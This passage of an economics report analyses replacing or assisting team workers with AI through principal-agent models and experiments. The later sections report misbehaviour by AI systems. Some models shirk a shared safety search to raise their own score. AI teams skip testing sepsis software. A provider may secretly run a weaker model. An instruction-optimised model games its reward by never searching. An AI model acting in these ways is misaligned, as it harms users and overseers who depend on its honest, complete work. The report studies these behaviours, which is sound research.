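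Differences between workers can change which one the AI should replace. Cheng and colleagues accept that a middle worker might be replaced if she is less skilled or more expensive than the others. In the example, if her effort cost more than 1.5 and the others' still cost 1, always replacing her would be cheaper than never replacing her.

The amount of AI available matters most. If the bank had enough AI for two steps and always used it, the one remaining worker would need a wage of 2 in any position, and the total cost would be 4. With enough for all three steps, the cost would be 3. The first AI therefore saves the bank 0.21, the second a further 0.27 and the third 1. Cheng and colleagues say that a bank with unlimited AI would replace everyone, and that their results on wages and randomizing would then no longer apply. Judging by these costs, a mixed team may not last long once AI becomes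 plentiful, because the last worker costs the bank so much.

### Giving the AI part of a job

In one extension, the AI can do a fraction of a worker's task. Suppose it does half of the first step. The first worker's effort now costs only 0.5, but if she shirks, the AI's half is enough to complete the step half the time, and then nobody notices. Her pay has to satisfy

pay − 0.5 = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.125) × pay,

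which gives 1.14, the same as for the whole job. The bank would pay that and another 0.5 for the AI. Cheng and colleagues find that it should therefore replace either a whole job or none of it.

This follows from assuming that the AI's share can substitute for the worker's. Suppose instead that both halves are essential and the next worker can see whether the whole step is finished. The bank could then give the AI half of the last step, pay the last worker 1 and leave the other two wages unchanged. The total would be 1.14 + 1.33 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.98, less than under the best random plan. Partial automation may well be worthwhile for work that needs both parts, such as drafting and signing a contract.

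### Star-shaped teams

Suppose two analysts work at the same time, and a manager sees what both have done before doing the final step. With the same probabilities, this star-shaped team costs 4.67 if everyone is human. Replacing either analyst with AI lowers the cost to 4.33, and it doesn't matter which one the bank chooses or whether it randomizes. Replacing the manager would raise the cost to 5, because nobody would be watching the analysts. The bank should therefore keep the manager, who earns the most.

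The AI also makes the shape of the team less important. The star costs 0.19 more than the chain without the AI, and the AI reduces this difference to 0.07.

### An AI that shirks on purpose

An AI that shirks whenever the worker before it has shirked could replace the last worker without protecting anyone from the consequences of shirking. The first two wages would stay at 1.14 and 1.33, and the bank's total cost would fall to 3.48. Cheng and colleagues find that the bank should then always replace the last worker rather than randomize. The AI would never shirk as long as everyone else worked.

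The bank might not want to carry out this threat. If the middle worker has shirked, the AI could still raise the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5. For a loan worth more than about 6.5 to the bank, that increase would justify the cost of having the AI work. A human last worker shirks in this situation out of self-interest, but the bank would have to program the AI to act against the bank's interests and then leave the program alone. If the AI wrongly concluded that a colleague had shirked, it would also spoil a good loan.

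An AI that can see whether the middle worker did her step could report it. If the bank pays her only when the loan succeeds and the AI confirms that she worked, a wage of 1 is enough to get her to work. The AI can do its own step every time, the first worker gets 1.33, and the total is 3.33, which is lower than with the AI that shirks. Cheng and colleagues don't consider this because in their model the bank learns only whether the project succeeded.

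### Turning down a cheaper machine

The bank in these examples always has some use for an AI that costs no more than a person's effort. In *Managing automation in teams*, Dogan and Yildirim (2022) find that a firm may refuse a machine that is both cheaper than an employee and certain to work. In their model, two employees work together period after period and can see each other's effort. The firm gets a separate good or bad evaluation of each employee, which depends partly on luck. It can replace one of them with a machine, and everyone knows if it does.

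Suppose effort costs 1, an evaluation is good 80% of the time after effort and 40% after shirking, and employees value the next period at 90% of the current one. If the firm pays each employee for his own good evaluations, it must pay him 2.5 for each one, or 2 per period on average. If it pays the two employees only when both evaluations are good, each will work for a bonus of 2.16, or 1.38 per period on average. An employee who shirked would gain at first, but his colleague would respond by shirking in every later period.

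The two employees together therefore cost 2.76. If a machine replaces one, the other costs 2 because they no longer have a colleague to answer to. The firm gains from the machine only if it costs less than 0.76, so it would reject a machine that cost 20% less than an employee's effort.

In the loan example, the bank could replace the first worker without raising anyone's wage, because she wasn't helping to keep anyone else working. When two workers watch each other, each helps hold down the other's pay, so replacing either one would raise the other's wage.

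Dogan and Yildirim also find that a firm may refuse a machine when it has its employees compete. Suppose luck gives both employees good evaluations 70% of the time. The rest of the time, an employee's evaluation is good with probability 0.5 if he works and 0.2 if he shirks. A good evaluation is therefore weak evidence of effort, and an employee working alongside a machine would cost 9.44 on average. Suppose the firm instead keeps both employees and pays each one only when his evaluation is good and his colleague's is bad. If they value the next period at a tenth of the current one, the pair costs 3.70, including the extra pay needed to stop them from taking turns shirking, so the firm would refuse even a free machine.

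This second case assumes that the firm ignores the machine's results. If the same luck affected the machine, the firm could pay the remaining employee only when he did well and the machine didn't. He would then cost 1.67, because he couldn't arrange to take turns shirking with a machine. Adding a machine that cost as much as a person's effort would bring the total to 2.67, so the firm should automate after all.

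The same kind of comparison can't make the machine worthwhile in the first case. There, the employees' evaluations depend only on their own effort and on luck that is separate for each, so the firm would learn nothing about the employee's effort from the machine's results. Dogan and Yildirim find that the firm always gains from the machine if it pays each employee independently from the start, since there is no interaction between the employees to lose.

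In an extension, the machine helps both employees instead of replacing one. It makes effort easier, but it also makes good evaluations more common whether or not the employees work. A firm that has its employees compete always adopts the machine, because luck they share doesn't affect who ranks higher. Other firms may refuse it.

### An experiment with an AI teammate

*Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) tested what happens when an AI replaces one member of a human team. The AI was the computer player built into a Nintendo game in which players have one minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe without getting in one another's way. The experiment was scheduled for October 2019 to February 2020 (AEA RCT Registry, 2019), well before today's language models.

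Kogut reports in *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (Harvard Business Review, 2024) that 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds, with two teams sharing a screen as a "firm". After six rounds, the AI replaced one member of some teams. Playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for the human players, and only 3% of the humans did better.

Even so, in the first round after the change, teams with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that kept their original members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone by the final round. Performance fell the most in teams of weaker players, while the most skilled teams did slightly better with the AI than before. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people also became less productive individually and bumped into their teammates more often.

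The drop in effort looks more like people learning to play with an unfamiliar partner than a response to weaker incentives. The models would predict a drop if the firm brought in an AI without raising anyone's pay. The bonus depended on the whole team's performance, so a player with a strong AI partner had less to lose by easing off. But that incentive would have lasted until the end of the game, and the gap in performance had closed by then. Some players may also have tried less hard because they disliked the change, since 84% said they preferred human teammates and surveys found less trust after the AI joined.

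Any new partner might disrupt a team, so the researchers planned to give a third of the groups a new human player instead of an AI. Kogut reports that when an AI joined a team, the all-human team next to it also did worse in the first round, which accounted for as much of the firm's lost output as the drop in the AI's own team. A new human player had no such effect on the neighbouring team. *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"* (Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, 2019) predicted before the experiment that an AI would lower team performance, which makes it less likely that the researchers found the result by searching through the data.

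The experiment can't show whether Cheng and colleagues are right about which worker to replace. The players moved at once, knew when they had an AI partner, and could fail through poor coordination as well as lack of effort. A closer test would have people do separate steps in order, hide the AI from some teams, and measure how much pay it took to keep people working when their steps came before or after the AI's.

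## How delegating a decision differs from replacing a worker

In the last section, the bank's managers gave an AI one fixed step of a loan. The delegation models mostly give the AI something less definite, such as the choice of a loan size, and sometimes an employee hands it over without the bank knowing. The two kinds of model compare as follows:

| | Delegating to an AI | Replacing a team member with an AI |
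|---|---|---|
| Who chooses to use the AI | The principal, or an employee deciding how to do her own work | The manager |
| What the AI receives | Usually a choice, sometimes a task | A task |
| Whose effort is at risk | The person who could have found or checked the answer | The workers who remain |
| Whether the AI's aims matter | Often, and in some models they are the whole problem | No, because the AI always does its step |
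| Who observes its use | The principal, unless an employee delegates privately | The manager, but perhaps not the coworkers |
| Who receives the gain | Whoever delegates, sometimes at others' expense | Mainly the manager, who pays less rent, and some of the remaining workers |

Some models fit only loosely in their column. The AI in Fudenberg and Liang's hospital only makes recommendations, but the hospital acts on them, so in practice the AI decides which patients the hospital treats. In the model by Huang and colleagues, the AI has no aims, and the conflict of interest is between the employee and the bank. If the employee weighed success, failure and effort exactly as the bank does, an AI could never make the bank worse off, because she would use it only when that suited them both.

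### Why a worse AI can serve the principal better

In both kinds of model, people work because their effort affects what they receive, and a dependable AI can reduce that effect, though for different reasons. In the authority model, the employee and the AI look for the same answer, so when one finds it, the other's work is often wasted. In the team model, members do separate steps, and a colleague's effort is worth just as much when an AI does a later step as when a diligent person does it. The AI weakens incentives there only because it keeps working after someone has shirked, when a person would have given up.

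A "worse" AI therefore means something different in each model. In the delegation model, it is a less reliable AI that fails more often, and the bank accepts those failures to keep the employee working. In the team model, it is an AI that would copy a shirker, which normally costs the bank nothing because everyone works. With a dependable AI, the employee with fixed pay works less, whereas the team's manager raises wages until everyone works as before.

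In both earlier examples, the bank did even better with a dependable AI and better information, either by running the AI first or by having it report on a coworker.

### When a worker uses an AI in secret

The following example, which is this report's own, adds the private choice that Huang and colleagues study to the three-worker team. The last worker earns a wage of 2 if the loan succeeds. His effort costs him 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, so the wage is just high enough to make him work.

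Now suppose he can secretly use an AI that costs him k and does his step with probability r. He doesn't check the result. His payoff from using it is

2 × (0.5 + 0.5r) − k = 1 + r − k.

Working himself gives him 1, so he delegates when r exceeds k.

Suppose a successful loan is worth 10, with k = 0.1 and r = 0.5. The chance of success falls to 0.75, and he gains 0.4. Total surplus falls by 1.6, from 10 − 3 = 7 to 7.5 − 2 − 0.1 = 5.4.

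The last column of this table shows what happens if the manager instead replaces him openly, on every loan, with an AI that always works and costs the bank 1:

| | He does the work | He secretly uses the AI | The manager replaces him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Bank's payoff | 5.52 | 4.14 | 5.67 |
| First worker's payoff | 0.14 | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Middle worker's payoff | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |
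| Last worker's payoff | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 7.00 | 5.40 | 7.00 |

When the last worker is openly replaced, he loses his rent to the bank and his two colleagues, and the total stays the same. If he secretly delegates instead, he gains 0.4 and everyone else loses 2.0. His colleagues don't know that the loan has become riskier, so they keep working for wages that no longer make the work worthwhile.

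When k is 0.1, his delegating lowers total surplus for any r between 0.1 and 0.82. The bank would not have chosen the AI he uses. If it openly gave the last step to an AI with r = 0.5, it would have to pay the other two workers more, and its payoff would be 4.07 instead of 5.52, even if the AI cost only 0.1.

Peer monitoring doesn't prevent this. If the first worker had the secret AI, she would also gain r − k, because the bank pays each worker just enough to make effort worth its cost, and the AI delivers a share r of that benefit. But whenever her AI failed, the next worker would see an unfinished step and shirk, and so would the last. The chance of success would fall to 0.56, and total surplus would fall by about 2.5. Her AI's failures do more damage because of this chain reaction, which is also why the bank can pay her so little.

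The arrangement also depends on the middle worker not knowing that the last worker is using an AI. If she finds out, working earns her nothing on average, while shirking earns her 0.5, because the AI may still do the last step. She will then shirk unless the bank raises her wage.

The bank could get the last worker to do the step himself by paying him 3.6, but it would be cheaper to make the AI's failures visible to him. If he could see without effort that the AI had failed, then at a wage of 2 he would get 1.4 whether he did the step himself or left it undone, so a slightly higher wage would make him finish the job. Total surplus would be 7.4, more than without the AI. But if his colleagues knew about the AI, their wages would have to rise, and the bank would get only about 5.17.

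### Do AI agents shirk?

Open replacement works in this example because the bank's AI never shirks. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a common view of AI and quote a 2025 report by Foucault and colleagues, who write that AI doesn't grow sloppy when bored or tired. In the same passage, they warn that an obedient AI brings agency problems of its own. Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of what these problems might be.

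Malenfant tested AI models in a game based on Holmström's team problem. Two AIs each have a decision to make, and one of the options is unsafe. Only the other AI can find out which, by paying for a search. An AI that searches also gives up a safe reward of 0.35 for itself. In the most controlled version, the partner follows a script, and a search guarantees a team success worth 1 in total. If the AI's share of that is α and the search costs k, searching raises its own score only if

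α > 0.35 + k.

With a search cost of 0.1, an AI should search if it receives half the team reward but not if it receives 40%, even though the team would still benefit from the search.

Three models followed this rule closely. The table shows how often they searched when doing so would lower their own score by 0.05, leave it unchanged, or raise it by 0.05:

| Model | Score falls | Score unchanged | Score rises |
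|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | almost 100% |

Anthropic's Fable 5 searched in 97.9% of all decisions where searching would lower its own score, compared with 46.3% for Opus. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they had not misread the incentives. In some of their written reasoning, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other AI from making an unsafe choice.

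Still, Fable wasn't a dependable teammate in the full game, where its partner was another AI and not a script. It searched in only 56% of cases when searching was free and 6% when it cost 0.15, and its team never succeeded. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol searched 70% of the time even at a cost of 0.30, twice the cost at which a self-interested player with an equal share would stop. How much an AI shirks seems to depend heavily on both the setting and the model.

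The game also gave each of these AIs a private score, and so a reason to shirk that a bank wouldn't have to create. An AI that skipped an unrewarding search was arguably following its instructions. The results show that some AIs will neglect a shared goal when doing so improves their own score, which is a good reason not to score each AI in a team separately.

Teams of AIs can also perform badly even when all their members have the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AIs with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers. All the AIs ran on Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could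 not do both, so the researchers measured which target it missed.

Teams built software that caught a smaller share of cases than software built by a single AI. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for the two weakest models. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

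Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the average gap, and whether any AI attempted a fix accounts for the largest part of that. The link was much weaker for the news task, where it held consistently only for Opus 4.7. Another AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the behaviours by reading the transcripts, so the figures depend partly on its judgement.

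This differs from shirking in the economic sense because the AIs were not saving effort. They mostly stayed within their assigned tasks, which is often what a user wants. Even if an AI does its own step every time, as Cheng and colleagues assume, the project could still fail because nobody was assigned to check the whole. In their model, this cannot happen because a loan is certain to succeed once every step is done.

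Job design might fix this kind of problem, but pay would not. Having the AIs review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every AI programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one programmer who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change anyone's code. That programmer's role looks a lot like that of the specialist monitor Alchian and Demsetz recommended for human teams, except that their monitor needed a share of the profits as an incentive.

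### How much work people hand to an AI partner

Ordinary workplaces often combine replacement and delegation. A firm gives someone an AI colleague, and the person decides how much work to leave to it. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied this with 2,234 people who made online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each person with another person or with an AI built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Partners could chat, write text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace for 40 minutes. The AI could do everything a person could except submit an advertisement.

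On average, people left 58% of the writing to their AI partners. The average for human partners is 50% by definition, because whatever one member of a human pair doesn't write, the other does. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show that people are more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person.

People with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, but they sent 56% more messages, and more of those messages were about the task. Someone who tells the AI what to write and lets it do the typing counts as delegating when measured by direct edits, but may not be working less. After people praised the AI's work, its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes. Praise had no significant effect of this kind in human pairs. People may have left more to the AI as they found out what it could do.

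People with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per person than people with a human partner. But an AI team had only one person, so it produced about a quarter fewer advertisements than a human pair. Ju and Aral conclude that the AI partly substitutes for a second person. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much the AI added or whether having it reduced people's effort.

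Independent raters scored the AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The AI teams' advertisements were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them about 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in click rates, cost per click or how long people spent reading the report. People who delegated more produced better text and less variety, but they chose how much to delegate, so other differences between them could explain this.

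In Cheng and colleagues' model, random replacement is more profitable if the manager can keep the AI's role secret. Ju and Aral's experiment also bears on whether a manager can do this. Participants weren't told until the end whether their partner was a human or an AI, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner thought it was an AI or weren't sure, compared with about 43% of those with a human partner. Secrecy may be hard to maintain when colleagues talk for 40 minutes. It would be easier in a workflow where each person sees only the finished step before theirs. Newer models may also be harder to recognize than GPT-4o was in October 2024.

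### Organizing a mixed team

Hadfield and Koh raise questions that draw on both theories. Developers can design AIs not to shirk, which would remove the classic problem of team production, but people may find AIs harder to control and coordinate with than human colleagues. AIs may also be better than people at monitoring other AIs, which can act too quickly for a person to follow or cheat in ways a person can't detect. A firm therefore has to decide who should work with whom, since coordination costs depend on whether a pair is two people, two AIs, or one of each.

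They describe a model by Zhong (2025) that answers part of the problem, but they offer no model of the whole. In Zhong's model, several decision-makers handle a case in turn, and each may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. To minimize errors, the firm should divide each decision-maker's chance of correcting an error by their chance of introducing one, then order the decision-makers from the lowest ratio to the highest.

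Suppose a loan officer corrects 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct files, while an AI corrects 60% and spoils 6%. The ratio of the correction rate to the spoiling rate is 20 for the officer and 10 for the AI, so the officer should go last. If half the files start with an error, 15.3% still have one at the end, compared with 16.5% in the opposite order. If the AI spoiled only 1% of correct files, its ratio would be 60 and it should go last.

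This ranking takes error rates as given, whereas in the team models the order also affects how hard people work. The two concerns are sometimes easy to reconcile. In the three-worker example, always giving the AI the first step costs the bank the same as always giving it the last, so the bank could choose whichever order is more accurate. Putting the AI in the middle would be worth the higher wages only if it raised the value of the loan by at least 0.67.

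*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes another reason the order of steps matters, from a model by Demirer and colleagues (2026). If an AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last one, so keeping the AI's steps together saves money. The benefit grows quickly as the AI improves. Raising its success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of completing three in a row from 51% to 86%.

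Cheng and colleagues find that a manager with several AIs should keep the remaining people next to one another, so that they can still see each other's work. A bank can satisfy both conditions by assigning the AI a block of steps at the start of the process and leaving the rest to people. The first person after the block can then check the AI's work. But neither model includes both reasons, and that person would also need an incentive to check properly.

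### Contracts for AI agents

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose treating an AI agent much like a hired worker. They assume that it maximizes the user's payment minus the cost of the computing it uses, and they accept that this partly conflates the AI with the company that provides it. The assumption is more convincing for the company than for the AI. The company pays for computing and has an obvious reason to use less of it, but Fable's behaviour in Malenfant's controlled test is hard to explain as Fable pursuing its own payoff.

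Common ways of charging for AI give providers poor incentives. Charging by the token, a short piece of text, rewards long answers, while a flat subscription rewards answers that cost the provider little to produce. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which became worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to a middle level. These changes also made the tool faster, so the example is weak evidence that Anthropic was saving money at its users' expense.

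The case for replacing workers is much weaker if AI providers can secretly run a weaker model. Suppose the provider of the AI in the last step of the loan can run either a strong model, which costs it 1 and always does the step, or a weak one, which costs nothing and never does. The bank can't see which model runs, so it must pay the provider 2 for each success to make the strong model worthwhile, the same as it paid the last worker. The other two wages are 1.33 and 2, so the total is 5.33, compared with 4.48 for the all-human team. Replacement saves money only if the strong model costs the provider less than about 0.57. If the bank could verify which model had run, it could pay the provider 1 and bring the total back to 4.33.

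Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen propose paying for results and inspecting selectively. They report a case study by Saig and colleagues (2026) in which a provider chooses among GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o without the user seeing which. The user can see the answer's length for free, and can pay to have the answer compared with one from another advanced model. Under the best contract, the user pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspects every short answer and pays $0.47 if it compares well. This leaves the user 14% better off than the best contract that pays by length alone. The figure is calculated from existing data on the three models' answers, and no provider has been shown to respond as predicted.

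Rewarding an AI for results can also teach it to get them without doing the work. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the instructions given to another model, Muse Spark 1.1. The method rewarded the overall score in the search game. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of cases where the model searched fell from 51% to 0.3%. In every game used for this, the unsafe option looked most valuable, so the model could avoid it without searching. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

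A bank that paid its AI provider only for loans repaid could make the same mistake. During a boom, an AI that approved everyone might earn as much as one that studied every application. Malenfant instead trained the AIs on pairs of cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options, and rewarded a search only for the improvement it caused. Muse and Opus then kept searching and succeeding when the pattern changed. A bank could similarly test its AI on applications that look alike but differ in a fact the AI would find only by investigating.
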